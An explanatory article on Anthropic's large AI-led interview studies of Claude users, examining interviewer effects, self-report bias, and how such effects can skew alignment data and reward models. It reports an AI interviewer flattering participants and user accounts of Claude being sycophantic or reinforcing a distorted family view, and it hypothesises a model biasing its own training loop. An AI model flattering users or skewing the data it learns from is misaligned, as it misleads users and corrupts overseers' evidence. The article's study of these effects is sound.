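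Before agreeing to take part, people learned that Anthropic would use their answers for research and might publish them without identifying details. The interviewer also told them that their answers would help shape how Anthropic thinks about AI. According to Anthropic's separate privacy page, the company also uses the answers to improve its models, keeps them for up to five years, and removes the user's ID before its product and research staff read them. If people had turned on Claude's memory feature, the interviewer could also draw on their earlier conversations. People who knew this might have found it harder to misdescribe how they used Claude, but probably few read the page.

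The interviewer also asked people not to share anything private, such as details of their health. Some must have held back for that reason, so the study is a poor test of how much people will disclose to an AI. *The Social Desirability Atlas*, a review of research on social desirability bias, warns that techniques meant to reduce the bias can make a subject seem more sensitive. A request to leave out private matters might do the same.

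Claude also did most of the coding. It assigned each person's main wish to a single category and their concerns to as many as applied, and it rated the attitude to AI expressed in each transcript from 1 to 7. It also picked out quotations, which staff then checked for identifying details.

AI can make mistakes when coding interviews. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, tried Google's NotebookLM on two sets of interviews, including some that a chatbot had conducted over WhatsApp. Nesta's *Six reasons why human-led qualitative research is safe from AI… for now* reports that the tool turned one person's remark into a theme and attributed quotations to the wrong participant. It also sometimes misread British understatement, taking "not bad" as unclear or negative. Claude may not have made the same mistakes, but its ratings of people's attitudes depend on reading such remarks correctly in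 70 languages.

### From productivity to family time

The largest group, 18.8 percent, wanted AI to help them do better work. Many others began by talking about productivity but described other goals when the interviewer asked what the extra productivity would make possible. Claude classified 11.1 percent of people as wanting free time for family, friends and leisure. According to Anthropic, some people who said they wanted to automate emails "in actuality" wanted more time with their family.

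This is good evidence that a follow-up question changes what researchers record. If they had used a form with only the magic-wand question, they would have recorded these people as wanting productivity. But this isn't evidence that an AI gets a different answer than a human interviewer would, because a human would probably have asked much the same follow-up.

The wording of the probe may have influenced the answers somewhat. In one transcript the interviewer asked, "what does that free you up to actually do?" In the other it asked what the help would "open up in your life". Both questions imply that the wish is a means to something else, and the second suggests an answer outside work. But neither participant mentioned family. One wanted to direct projects like the conductor of an orchestra, and the other wanted to make more indie games, so people could evidently still answer in their own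 way.

The percentages for better work and free time also depend partly on how much weight Claude gave to later answers, because it had to choose one main wish for each person. Suppose a man says he wants AI to handle his emails and, after the probe, that he would like to be home for dinner. Claude would count him towards better work if it used his first answer and towards free time if it used his second.

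It is harder to say whether the second answer is more accurate. Anthropic's phrase "in actuality" implies that it is, but he may want both things, one for the sake of the other. Almost any practical wish leads to family, health or freedom if someone asks often enough what it is for. The experiment by Austin and colleagues on immigration and tariffs also suggests that people can form a view while explaining themselves.

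Some answers do seem to describe wishes that people had before the interview. An office worker in Colombia said that AI had made work more efficient, and that last Tuesday "it allowed me to cook with my mother instead of finishing tasks". The worker was recalling a particular evening, and the interviewer could hardly have created the wish to spend it that way. But a freelance software engineer in France said, "The ratio of my work time to rest time hasn't changed at all." It would help to know how often people who say they want family time use the hours they save for more work.

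### Self-reports and usage logs

The first study allows a rough check of self-reports against behaviour. Anthropic divides AI use into augmentation, in which a person and the AI work on a task together, and automation, in which the AI does the task. Sixty-five percent of the professionals described their use as mainly augmentation and 35 percent as mainly automation. In Anthropic's logs of conversations with Claude, 47 percent of tasks were augmentation and 49 percent were automation, with the rest unclassified.

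Anthropic offers several explanations. The professionals may differ from the people in the logs, or may use other companies' AI for some tasks. A conversation can look like automation when the user reworks the result after the chat ends. People may also see their use as more collaborative than it is, or describe it inaccurately. Among its limitations, Anthropic lists social desirability bias and imperfect memory as possible reasons.

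Another explanation is that the two figures measure different things, because the interviews count people and the logs count tasks. Suppose that 65 percent of people use AI mainly for augmentation, and that it makes up 60 percent of their tasks. For the other 35 percent of people, it makes up 25 percent. If everyone does the same number of tasks, the share of augmentation is:

0.65 × 60% + 0.35 × 25% ≈ 48%

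That is almost exactly the figure in the logs, and nobody in the example has misreported anything.

Still, the professionals had a reason to understate how much AI did for them. In the general workforce, 69 percent mentioned the stigma of using AI at work, and saying that AI helps with a task sounds better than saying that AI does it. All 125 creative professionals said they wanted to stay in control of their work, but many then admitted that AI sometimes made the creative decisions. One artist described the split as "60% AI, 40% my ideas".

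These admissions show that people will tell an AI interviewer some unflattering things, even for publication. One fact-checker who had agreed to let strangers read the transcript told it, "I don't tell anyone my process." People may worry much more about particular colleagues than about readers in general. But even if people shading their answers caused the whole gap between the interviews and the logs, a human interviewer could have produced a larger or smaller gap.

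People also seem to underreport AI use when no interviewer is involved. In *Underreporting of AI Use*, Ling, Kale and Imas (2026) anonymously surveyed 338 students at the University of Chicago. About 60 percent said they used AI, but the figure was about 90 percent when they were asked about their peers. Researchers have long used questions about other people to reduce embarrassment, since respondents don't have to admit anything about themselves. When 98 students in a second survey were asked to explain the gap, many cited shame, such as the fear of seeming lazy or unable to do the work.

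The students may instead have overestimated how much others use AI, as the researchers acknowledge. The two percentages may also measure different things. The University of Chicago's account treats them as estimates of the same quantity, but according to The Hechinger Report, an education news site, 90 percent of students said they believed the average student uses AI. If 60 percent of students use it, the average student does, and everyone could truthfully have said so. On that reading, the gap would not show that anyone had hidden anything.

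Chat logs are firmer evidence of whether people use AI to complete studies. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) asked 2,500 workers on Prolific, a website that recruits people for research, whether they had ever used AI to help complete a study. When asked directly, 11 percent said yes. A list experiment, which hides individual answers, put the figure at 14 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper also examined the ChatGPT histories of 408 other workers, all weekly ChatGPT users, and found that 68 percent had used it to help complete a study.

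About 63 percent of the surveyed workers also used ChatGPT weekly. If they behaved like the workers in the logs, at least 43 percent of everyone surveyed should have said yes, which is three or four times as many as did.

Forgetting seems more likely than shame to be the main reason, because the list experiment should have removed most of the effect of shame. The workers in the logs had completed an average of about 1,750 studies each, and anyone who had used ChatGPT even once counted as a user. Only 13.5 percent of them had used it on at least 2 percent of their studies, which is close to the share of surveyed workers who said yes. Perhaps people took "have you ever" to mean "do you tend to".

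If so, an AI interviewer would gain little accuracy by being less judgemental. It might gain more by asking a follow-up question such as "Not even once, for a single question?", which a human interviewer could ask just as well.

Whether people overstate or understate their AI use also depends on the setting. In the Chicago Booth Review podcast *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, the host suggests that employees might exaggerate their AI use if their employer wants them to use it, and Alex Imas agrees that context matters. The professionals in Anthropic's study could have felt pressure in both directions, from colleagues who disapprove of AI and managers who want more of it.

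### Complaints about Claude, made to Claude

When a Claude-based interviewer questioned Claude users, 89 percent of them raised at least one concern about AI, and they raised 2.3 on average. About 11 percent worried about their wellbeing or about becoming dependent on AI, and about 11 percent, presumably with some overlap, worried that AI is too agreeable. This is more criticism than we would expect if people are polite to a computer that asks about itself.

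Some of the criticism was personal. A graduate student in the United States said, "I'd started telling Claude about things I couldn't even tell my partner", and compared it to an emotional affair. Another American said that Claude had reinforced a distorted view of their family and should have been more critical. A user in South Korea, who had lost a friend after turning to Claude during a quarrel, told the interviewer, "I should have talked with that friend, not you." This user still criticised the interviewer despite apparently seeing it as the same Claude that had been part of the problem.

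These answers count against a simple version of the politeness theory, in which people don't criticise a machine while talking to it. Politeness could still lead some people to hold back criticism. If 20 percent of users thought AI was too agreeable and half of them kept quiet, the study would still record that complaint from about 10 percent of users.

The interviewer also invited criticism by asking everyone how AI might develop in ways that went against their vision, so nobody had to be rude to raise a concern. The question was about AI in general and the future, so it was easier to answer politely than "What is wrong with Claude?"

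In both published transcripts, such a complaint came only in reply to the last question, which asked whether there was anything to add. One participant described a few days in "a pretty bad mental space" after a chatbot had encouraged them to dwell on their insecurities. The other said that chatbots should be less sycophantic because some people don't know when to stop. The first participant also said the remedy was mainly a change in culture, not in the product. That may be a sincere opinion or a polite way to avoid criticizing the company.

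The interviewer was itself rather flattering. It told both of these people they had made "a really thoughtful distinction" and told one that an answer was "beautifully articulated". Such praise could make it awkward to complain about flattery.

Politeness would probably affect what people say about the interviewer more than their other answers. In the first study, Anthropic asked the 1,250 professionals to rate their interview, and 97.6 percent gave it at least 5 out of 7. They may have enjoyed it or just been polite.

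Nearly 12 percent of users said that AI is too restricted, slightly more than said it is too agreeable. Users who want fewer restrictions also have a reason to complain forcefully to the company that sets them.

### Why the public survey can't settle the question

Claude rated 67 percent of the users' transcripts as positive about AI (5 or higher on a seven-point scale). In the same months, the polling company YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans for Anthropic (2026), using an ordinary online questionnaire. These respondents sounded much gloomier. 64 percent were worried about job losses, and only 15 percent trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used.

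It would be easy to conclude that people hide their worries from an AI interviewer. But the two studies differ in almost every respect.

| | Interviews with Claude users | Survey of the US public |
|---|---|---|
| People | 80,508 users in 159 countries | 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over, including people who don't use AI |
| Question about hopes | What AI would do for you, in your own words | Choose three from a list of 17 |
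| Question about fears | What would go against your vision, in your own words | Rate your worry about each of 20 harms |
| Worried about jobs | 22% (25% in North America) | 64% |
| Hope to cure disease or solve social problems | 9% (solving social problems, including disease, as main wish) | 48% (curing disease among top three) |
| Overall attitude | 67% positive, as rated by Claude | No overall score |

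Part of the gap between the studies comes from differences in who took part. In the public survey, 54 percent of Americans who use AI at work every day were worried about job losses, compared with 70 percent of those who don't use it.

Even 54 percent is more than double the figure for North American users in the interviews. The type of question is probably the main reason for this gap. The survey showed people a list of harms and counted anyone at least "somewhat worried" about one as worried. In the interviews, people had to bring up job losses themselves, and most stopped after two or three concerns. Someone somewhat worried about jobs would count as worried in the survey but might never mention it in an interview.

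The figures for hopes show the same thing. Nearly half of Americans chose curing disease from a list of what AI might do for everyone. The AI interviewer asked what AI could do in people's own lives, and someone in good health would more naturally mention help with emails. The different questions could produce this difference even if everyone in both studies answered candidly.

The 67 percent figure comes from Claude's judgement of whole conversations that began with hopes. The survey asked about particular hopes and fears, so it has no equivalent figure.

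### Sceptics and second-language speakers

Nesta's trials suggest that an average can hide large differences between people. *Can AI drive innovation in qualitative research?* describes the first trials, in which an AI conducted almost 200 interviews and many answers were only a few words long. The researchers thought that one interview by a person could yield as many useful insights as dozens by the AI. This may be partly because the AI interviews lasted about 15 minutes, while human ones usually last 30 to 60. The AI also often failed to follow up.

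Some people felt less judged in the AI interview than they would in an ordinary one. Others treated it as a test and looked up the "correct" answers with a search engine or ChatGPT. If someone looks up a government scheme before saying what they know about it, their answer will be detailed and correct, but it won't show how well the public understands the scheme. Having a human interviewer in the room would probably prevent this.

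People can now reply to Nesta's AI interviewer with voice messages. Mallory Durran, Nesta's chief technology officer, told O'Connor that people who were suspicious of AI still gave short answers, while others found it less judgemental and easier than looking another person in the eye. People who used a language other than English said far more than Nesta had heard in face-to-face interviews.

The last result may have more to do with language than with AI. People can talk to the AI in whichever language they like, so a fair comparison would be with a human interviewer who also speaks that language. This matters for the claim that people open up to machines, though perhaps not much for Nesta in practice, since it can't easily hire an interviewer for every language in London.

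Sceptics' short answers could distort a study like Anthropic's. The coding software would count one concern from a sceptic who writes little more than "I don't trust it", but may count four from an enthusiast who writes 500 words. The people with the most serious doubts could then appear to have the fewest concerns. Sceptics are also less likely to accept the invitation, so the results may underrepresent their views for that reason too.

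Nesta has published less on sensitive subjects. In *Testing AI-powered interviewers with vulnerable groups*, five parents in London looked at questions about stress and childbirth, and generally thought the AI would be a safe, non-judgemental listener. But the researchers only asked how comfortable the parents would feel answering, and did not ask about their own experiences. The project team worried that parents might mistake the interviewer for a support service and disclose a great deal, hoping for help they would not get.

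### Objections from qualitative researchers

Cotter, De and Kumar (2026), in *Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI’s Contributions*, argue that Anthropic collected qualitative data without doing qualitative research. They object that the interviewer follows fixed instructions and can't respond to what a person leaves unsaid. They also note that Anthropic did not disclose the instructions behind the interviewer's follow-up questions.

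The transcripts partly answer the first point. After one participant compared themselves to a conductor, the interviewer returned to the comparison throughout and linked it to later answers. It also went back to an earlier remark about a fear of no longer being useful. Anthropic says the interviewer could not hear a hesitation or see a frown, but some people talk more easily when nobody can see their face. The complaint about undisclosed instructions is harder to answer, because readers need the instructions to judge whether a probe led people towards family time, and a few transcripts from participants cannot replace them.

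They also object that an AI has no background or life experience. Someone who grew up poor may find it easier to discuss debt with an interviewer who did too. The best reply is that no team of human interviewers could match the backgrounds of 80,000 people, and a bad match can inhibit someone as much as a good one can help. The AI at least has the same background for everyone, though not a neutral one, since participants knew that the company selling the product they were discussing had built the interviewer.

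Cotter and colleagues also think that an AI can't reflect on how it affects the people it talks to. Anthropic's researchers can do this on its behalf, and to some extent they did, warning that people who know an AI is asking about AI may answer differently and that other researchers might interpret the same interviews differently. But human interviewers usually learn how they come across by being in the room, whereas reading all 80,508 transcripts at ten minutes each would take one person nearly seven years of full-time work. O'Connor worries that researchers will neither conduct interviews nor read the answers, and will see only a machine's interpretation of them.

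Fadi Najadat, a reader of the article, asks what else researchers could do when a study needs thousands of interviews in many languages. The question is fair if the aim is to compare small groups, such as tradespeople in Central Asia. For a worldwide percentage, so many interviews add little, because a random sample of 1,000 people would already give a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, and a larger sample would not correct a shift caused by how people are asked.

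Anthropic acknowledges that its second study was biased towards positive answers for two reasons. It interviewed people who found Claude useful enough to keep using it, and it asked about hopes first. The company's survey of the public helps with the first problem because it includes people who don't use AI, but its questions were different.

Anthropic replies in more detail about the order of the questions. People who valued a benefit of AI were more likely than others to fear the matching harm. For example, those who valued emotional support were three times as likely to fear dependence. Anthropic argues that if the order of the questions had caused this pattern, it should be about equally strong for every subject. The ratio actually ranged from 1.6 to 3.0.

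This shows that the order of the questions is probably not the whole explanation, but its effect could vary by topic. The interviewer asked what would go against the vision the person had just described, which is close to asking for its downside. Dependence is an obvious downside of emotional support. Someone who hopes to start a business with AI has less reason to think next of losing a job to it, and the link was weakest for economic hopes and fears.

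The first study also gives only a snapshot of people's views. Anthropic's terms for interviews after March 23, 2026 allow it to compare one person's answers across several studies, which could show whether someone who said they wanted family time when probed still wants it months later. Anthropic says it may also combine answers with summaries of how people use Claude, and share them with outside researchers or journalists if participants agree. But people who know this might be more careful about what they say.

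## How interview effects enter the data used to align AI

Researchers have shown that how a question is asked can change both people's answers and the model trained on them. This has been shown for labels entered on a screen and, in a simple game, for choices between two options. It is still an inference that the same happens with AI interviews. Anthropic's announcement of its interviewer doesn't explain how an answer gets from a transcript into training.

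### Four routes into a model

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, describe the best-known alignment method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Paid workers compare or rank possible replies to a message. The developer uses these choices to train a reward model, which predicts how highly people would score any reply, and then adjusts the main model to produce replies with high scores. Workers enter their choices in an on-screen form, so there is no interviewer to impress, but they may still think about whoever checks their work. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) point out in *Position* that some labelling tasks include items with known answers to catch careless workers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes, as a hypothesis to test, that working conditions could push many workers' choices in the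 same direction.

People also rate replies inside ordinary chats, where the product that wrote the reply asks for the rating and nobody seems to be reading the ratings. This resembles the old experiment in which a computer tutor asked students to rate its teaching, so politeness might raise the scores. Such ratings can also be unstable. Ghafouri and colleagues examined PRISM, a research dataset of ratings of chatbot replies. One person said "Hello", got a greeting and an offer of help, and rated the same exchange 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. When the same person rated two nearly identical exchanges, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20 percent of cases.

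Interview effects can enter in a third way, through written principles. The developer writes a short list of principles, often called a constitution, and a model uses it to compare replies in place of paid workers. In Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI project, members of the public weren't interviewed but suggested principles on a website, where other participants could read and vote on them. The site then picked out those with broad support. Klingefjord and colleagues complain that the results included statements like "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should always do the right thing". Few people would vote against the second, so support for it is little evidence of what anyone wants.

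In the fourth route, a model interviews people. Anthropic presents its interviews as a continuation of the constitution project and says they can help "improve the character and training process of Claude itself". Claude asks the questions, and Anthropic is the obvious audience because it tells people it will use their answers.

Knowing that their answers will train an AI may change what people say, for reasons that have little to do with embarrassment or politeness. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and neither gets anything if the other rejects the split. Participants who were told that their decisions would train an AI to play were more likely to reject unfair splits, even when this cost them money. According to WashU's *Humans change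 their own behavior when training AI*, an account from the researchers' university, they kept doing so after learning that their decisions no longer trained anything.

These players apparently chose what they wanted the AI to learn. Someone who tells an AI interviewer that AI should be patient and fair may likewise be describing how it should treat everyone, while privately wanting it to be quick. A developer might well prefer the public-spirited answer, but would be wrong to treat it as a report of what that person needs.

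### How a screen layout changed labels and models

Survey researchers have studied the first route most closely, because labelling closely resembles a web survey. Eckman and colleagues note that in both, people read an item, pick from fixed answers and take shortcuts when they get tired. Unlike a survey respondent, a labeller usually judges hundreds of similar items, and the aim is to teach a model a pattern rather than to estimate what share of the public holds a view. But "Which of these two replies is more helpful?" is an opinion question, and answers to opinion questions are especially sensitive to wording and order.

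Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, tested how much the layout of a labelling task affects the labels. They randomly assigned each of 917 Americans to one of five layouts for labelling tweets for hate speech and for offensive language. All five layouts used the same 3,000 tweets and the same definitions, and three people labelled each tweet in each layout.

| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
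|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen, tick any that apply | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

The question format that produced the most hate speech labels had a rate a quarter higher than the format that produced the fewest. People who see a list may tick only the first label that fits, whereas separate yes-or-no questions make them consider each label. But yes-or-no questions also encourage people to say yes regardless of the content, so the higher rates aren't necessarily more accurate. Tiredness may also affect the labels, because people who went through all their tweets twice gave fewer positive labels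 on whichever question came second. A later experiment by Beck and colleagues, which Eckman and colleagues cite, found that people were less likely to flag tweets that appeared later in the task.

Kern and colleagues then trained a separate set of models on the labels from each layout, using BERT, a small language model that is good at classifying text. The models trained on one-screen labels disagreed most with the others about which tweets were offensive. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, they scored 0.68 to 0.75 against models from the other four layouts, which scored 0.86 to 0.90 against each other. Random variation in training can't easily explain that pattern, so the layout evidently changed what the models learned. The models showed no such clear divide on hate speech.

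The effect on accuracy was smaller and harder to interpret. Models trained on the one-screen labels were the worst at predicting offensive language, even on other one-screen labels, which suggests that this layout produced noisier data. But models generally did no better on labels from the layout they were trained on than on labels from another. They should have done better if they had fully learned how that layout affected the labels. The accuracy measure may hide some of this advantage because it averages a model's success on offensive and inoffensive tweets, and a model that flags slightly more of both will do better on the offensive tweets but worse on the inoffensive ones.

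Labellers increasingly check an AI's suggestion instead of labelling from scratch. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) tested this by asking people whether figures that an AI had extracted from tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions were correct. According to Eckman (2025) in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, the result shows that such suggestions can bias the labels. An AI interviewer that asks someone to confirm a summary gives them much the same task, but there is no table to check the answer against.

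### When a reward model learns the shift

The effect on RLHF is easiest to see in the formula that developers commonly use for choices between two replies, with one term added for the way of asking:

P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B + δ)

Here r_A and r_B measure how much people value replies A and B, and δ measures how much the mode shifts choices towards A. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability, and σ(0) is 50 percent.

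Suppose people value a warm reply, A, and a plain reply, B, equally, but something about how they are asked, perhaps a friendly chat window, shifts their choices towards A by δ = 0.4. About 60 percent then choose A, since σ(0.4) ≈ 0.60. The developer's formula has no δ, so it fits this result only if r_A − r_B is about 0.4, and the reward model learns a preference for warmth that people don't have.

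Collecting more comparisons makes the biased result look more certain. With 100 choices, a result of 60 percent has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the developer might suspect chance. With 10,000 choices, the margin is about 1 point. Randomly swapping the positions of the replies would cancel out a tendency to pick the one on the left, but not a push towards warmer replies, because a reply is equally warm in either position.

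The same δ matters much less when people have a clear preference. If they value the plain reply more by 2, δ raises the share choosing the warm reply, A, only from 12 to 17 percent. If they value the plain reply more by just 0.2, δ reverses the result, and 55 percent choose the warm reply. Questions about tone, tact and values probably produce more of these close calls than questions about whether a sum is right.

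Training can then enlarge a small preference. In a common version of RLHF, a 60–40 preference for the warm reply corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.4. Training to the mathematical optimum would multiply the odds of that reply by e^(0.4/β), where β sets how strongly training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. If β is 0.1 and the model was equally likely to give either reply, it would end up giving the warm one about 98 percent of the time. Real training may stop far short of that, but it won't necessarily reproduce the 60–40 split among people.

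Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) showed in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that changing the interface can change the reward function learned from people's choices. They taught everyone the same scoring rules for a game in which a delivery vehicle crosses a grid, so that everyone had the same true values. People then compared pairs of routes. One group also saw how many points each route had earned, a second saw how far each route fell short of the best possible play, and a third saw neither. The two measures can rank routes differently, for instance when one vehicle has reached its goal by a wasteful path and another is still on its way by the best one.

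People's choices moved towards whichever measure the screen displayed, although nobody had told them to use it. Reward functions trained on the choices of the two influenced groups led to near-optimal play more often than those trained on the third group's choices, at almost every amount of data. Teaching people to calculate a measure also changed their choices, but it improved the learned reward functions for only one of the two measures. Changing only the wording of the question had less consistent effects.

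Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues see a way to get better data in steering people's choices toward the measure the training algorithm assumes. This is reasonable when the designer knows what that measure is, but an interface designed without considering it could just as easily push choices away from it. Their experiment used a small game with known scores, so applying its results to conversations about values is an inference.

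Collecting many ratings doesn't always seem to cancel out the odd ones. Ghafouri and colleagues looked at PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate from 0 to 100 how harmful a request to an AI is. They found that the same person sometimes gave very different scores to requests that meant the same thing. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to sabotage a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another version of it. The less consistent half of the raters scored requests 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Leaving out the highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of requests.

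Part of the link between harshness and consistency may be an artefact of the scale. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 can't vary much between ratings, so harsh raters will tend to look consistent whether or not their views are firmer. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting these raters would improve a reward model.

### Letting a model find out what someone wants

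Some researchers want to replace labels with conversation. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) propose generative active task elicitation (GATE). A language model gets a short description of a decision it will have to make for someone, such as which articles to recommend. It then asks the person questions, choosing each one based on the whole conversation so far. In one version it makes up cases for the person to judge, in another it asks yes-or-no questions, and in a third it asks open questions. After five minutes, a model reads the transcript and predicts how the person would decide new cases.

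The researchers tested GATE with 388 people on recommending articles, deciding which email addresses a website should accept, and judging when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. After the conversation, people judged new cases, and the researchers measured how much probability the model had given to their answers. GATE's predictions were better than those based on the usual alternative, a paragraph people wrote describing what they wanted, in 6 of 10 comparisons, and in 7 of 10 when the measure also rewarded learning quickly. The advantage was statistically significant for articles and email addresses but not for the moral question.

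This is a better test than counting words, because it measures whether the conversation helps predict what the person does afterwards. It also exposed a weakness of written statements, since one participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com or co.uk" and then accepted one ending in ".edu". But the new cases were also questions on a screen, answered straight after the conversation. If someone gave a respectable answer about stealing bread both times, the model would predict the second answer correctly, and the test would count this as a success.

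Li and colleagues checked whether the conversations had changed people's preferences. They compared the share of people who said yes to each new case after a conversation and after writing a paragraph, found similar results, and concluded that the conversations had not changed preferences. But each method had only 20 to 30 people in each area, so the margin of error for one group on one question is around 20 points. The check could have detected a large shift across many questions, but was unlikely to detect one of 5 points. People who wrote a paragraph had also just thought about the topic, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of reflection itself.

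Some of the questions could have influenced people. In one published transcript, the model asked about the role of "societal systems and structures" in creating situations where someone feels compelled to steal. That wording presupposes that society creates such situations, and it might lead a person who had been thinking about shopkeepers to think about poverty.

Searches in early December 2026 found no later study that repeats this test with a newer model. The closest recent work is the experiment by Cuevas and colleagues on the values AI should have. In that experiment, tailored follow-up questions did not draw longer answers than fixed ones. Cuevas and colleagues did not test whether the transcripts predicted participants' later choices, so their result neither supports nor contradicts Li and colleagues.

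### Values cards and stories about wisdom

Moral graph elicitation, a method from Klingefjord and colleagues, combines many people's values into a map that a developer could train a model on, rather than predicting one person's choices. They define a value as something a person pays attention to when choosing and sees as part of living well, beyond its practical use. For example, when someone picks a restaurant to catch up with an old friend, looking for a place that allows intimate conversation reflects a value, while checking that it is open is only practical.

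In their trial, 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and politics, each chose one of three difficult messages a chatbot might get, from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose son refused to do his homework, or someone asking what weapons the January 6 rioters had used. A GPT-4 chatbot then asked them what an AI should consider when replying. If someone answered with a slogan, it asked what good the slogan was meant to protect, when they had lived by that value, or whom they admired for living by it. It then wrote a "values card" with a title and a list of things to pay attention to, which the person could edit. Ninety-seven percent of participants ended up with a card, including some who had started with a slogan like "Abortion is murder".

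GPT-4 then looked for pairs of cards in which the second value might be a wiser version of the first, and wrote a story about an imaginary person who moved from the first to the second. Participants read three such stories and said whether each person had become wiser. When a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow between the two values. The finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. To find the wisest values in a given context, the researchers used PageRank, a method for ranking web pages that gives more weight to links from highly ranked pages.

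Klingefjord and colleagues validated the method mainly by asking participants what they thought of it. About 89 percent felt well represented, and 89 percent thought their own value had ended up in a fair position. People whose first messages were more ideological felt just as well represented as others. "Informed Autonomy" was the most common value in conversations where women said they had had or considered an abortion, and it rose in the ranking as more people took part. The researchers take this as a sign that the method can find relevant experience without anyone choosing experts beforehand.

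These results show that people accepted the process, which matters for public trust in the outcome, but they are weaker evidence that the cards are accurate. A values card is a flattering summary that the AI writes and the person approves. In the experiment by Barari and colleagues, people approved most of the chatbot's summaries that human coders rejected. In the study by Klingefjord and colleagues, participants endorsed values from other people's scenarios as often as values from their own, at 38 percent for both. The researchers see this as evidence that the values apply widely, but it could also mean that the cards are agreeable enough to suit almost any situation.

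GPT-4's stories are a bigger problem, because the model had instructions to make each change seem like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people and that the model's biases could affect the graph. They could test whether the stories sway people by showing half the participants a story in which somebody changes in the opposite direction. If most people in both groups approved of the change they read about, the storytelling would explain the votes better than the values do. The graph contained only one small loop, which would be reassuring if people had often seen stories in both directions.

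Klingefjord and colleagues had not yet trained a model on the graph when they published. They suggest having people or a model rate how well each reply fits the winning value, then using those ratings for ordinary RLHF. Any influence from the interviewer or the stories would then enter the reward model in the same way as the influence of a screen layout.

### Eighty thousand answers with one shift

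Large numbers of interviews don't protect against this. For a simple random sample, the margin of error for a percentage near 50 is:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / n)

With the 80,508 interviews in Anthropic's study of Claude users, the margin of error is about 0.35 percentage points either way. Suppose that talking to an AI raises the share of people who say they want some particular thing from 50 to 55 percent. That shift is about 14 times as large as the margin of error. Interviewing four times as many people would halve the margin to about 0.17 points but would not reduce the 5-point shift.

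With a 5-point shift, 80,508 interviews would be about as accurate as a random sample of 100 people without one, because the typical sampling error with 100 people is also about 5 points. The 5-point shift is hypothetical, since nobody has measured the shift for questions like these. A shift of that size is plausible, though, because face-to-face and online answers differed by 9 points in the British survey of job satisfaction. The real study also didn't use a random sample, which adds a selection effect that the formula ignores.

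### A model that asks, codes and learns

With paid labellers, different people write the instructions, apply the labels and train the model, so their mistakes may partly cancel out. In Anthropic's interviews, Claude helps with every step, from drafting the questions to sorting the answers, and may later learn from the results. If Claude has a bias at one step, it may well have the same bias at the others.

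Suppose the model tends to treat work as a means to family life. It asks people what they would do with the time they save, classifies a mixed answer as a wish for family time, and then learns from the result that people want family time. This can happen even though nobody has lied and every step looks reasonable on its own.

How far such a loop would go depends on how much of the shift each new model passes on. In a made-up example, each round of interviews adds 5 points, and the next model carries half of the previous total shift into its own interviews. The total would be 5 points, then 7.5, then 8.75, eventually leveling off at 10. If each model carried over the whole shift, the total would grow by 5 points every round. A developer could break the loop by changing its interview instructions or relying mostly on other data.

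Some evidence suggests that models are unreliable at the sorting step. Cuevas and colleagues had a language model and human raters score the same interviews for quality and for how well they captured people's reasons, and the model's scores agreed poorly with the humans'. They had also refined the interviewer's prompts by testing them on respondents invented by a language model. This is a sensible way to find bugs, but it means that invented respondents helped shape the questions before any real employee answered them.

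Evidence differs a good deal from one link in this chain to the next.

| Link | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| The layout of a task changes people's labels | Shown in a randomised experiment (Kern and colleagues) |
| Changed labels change a model that sorts text | Shown, most clearly for offensive language (Kern and colleagues) |
| A changed interface changes choices and the reward function learned from them | Shown in a grid game (Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues) |
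| The same happens in RLHF for a large language model | Inferred from the formula and the smaller studies |
| An AI interviewer shifts what people say they want from AI | Not measured against a human interviewer or a form |
| Interview answers change how Claude behaves | Stated as an aim by Anthropic, with no published measurement of the effect |
| The changed model shifts the next round of answers | Inferred |

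Outside checks can interrupt the loop. Li and colleagues had a model ask the questions and make the predictions, but they checked those predictions against people's own judgements. Anthropic has released the transcripts of its 1,250 interviews with professionals, so other researchers can sort the answers again with different models or by hand. Neither check would show whether the interviewer influenced the people themselves during the interview.

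### Quick clicks and considered answers

There is a good case that a conversation gives better information about people's values than a click does, although the discussion so far has treated its influence as an error. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that a preference depends on how well someone understands the options, whereas a value is closer to what they care about. People can also learn during the conversation. If someone starts with a slogan about abortion and ends by describing how they would want a frightened girl to be treated, the second answer gives a model much more guidance. In the Klingefjord study, participants reported leaving with a clearer idea of what mattered to them, and 75 percent said they had gained respect for the others taking part.

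Ratings collected through clicks have distortions too. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that a health assistant trained on ratings could learn to say what patients find comforting in the moment instead of what helps them over time. They also point out that workers must rate even a routine greeting, which gives them no basis for a preference. A way of collecting feedback that encourages thought might reduce both problems.

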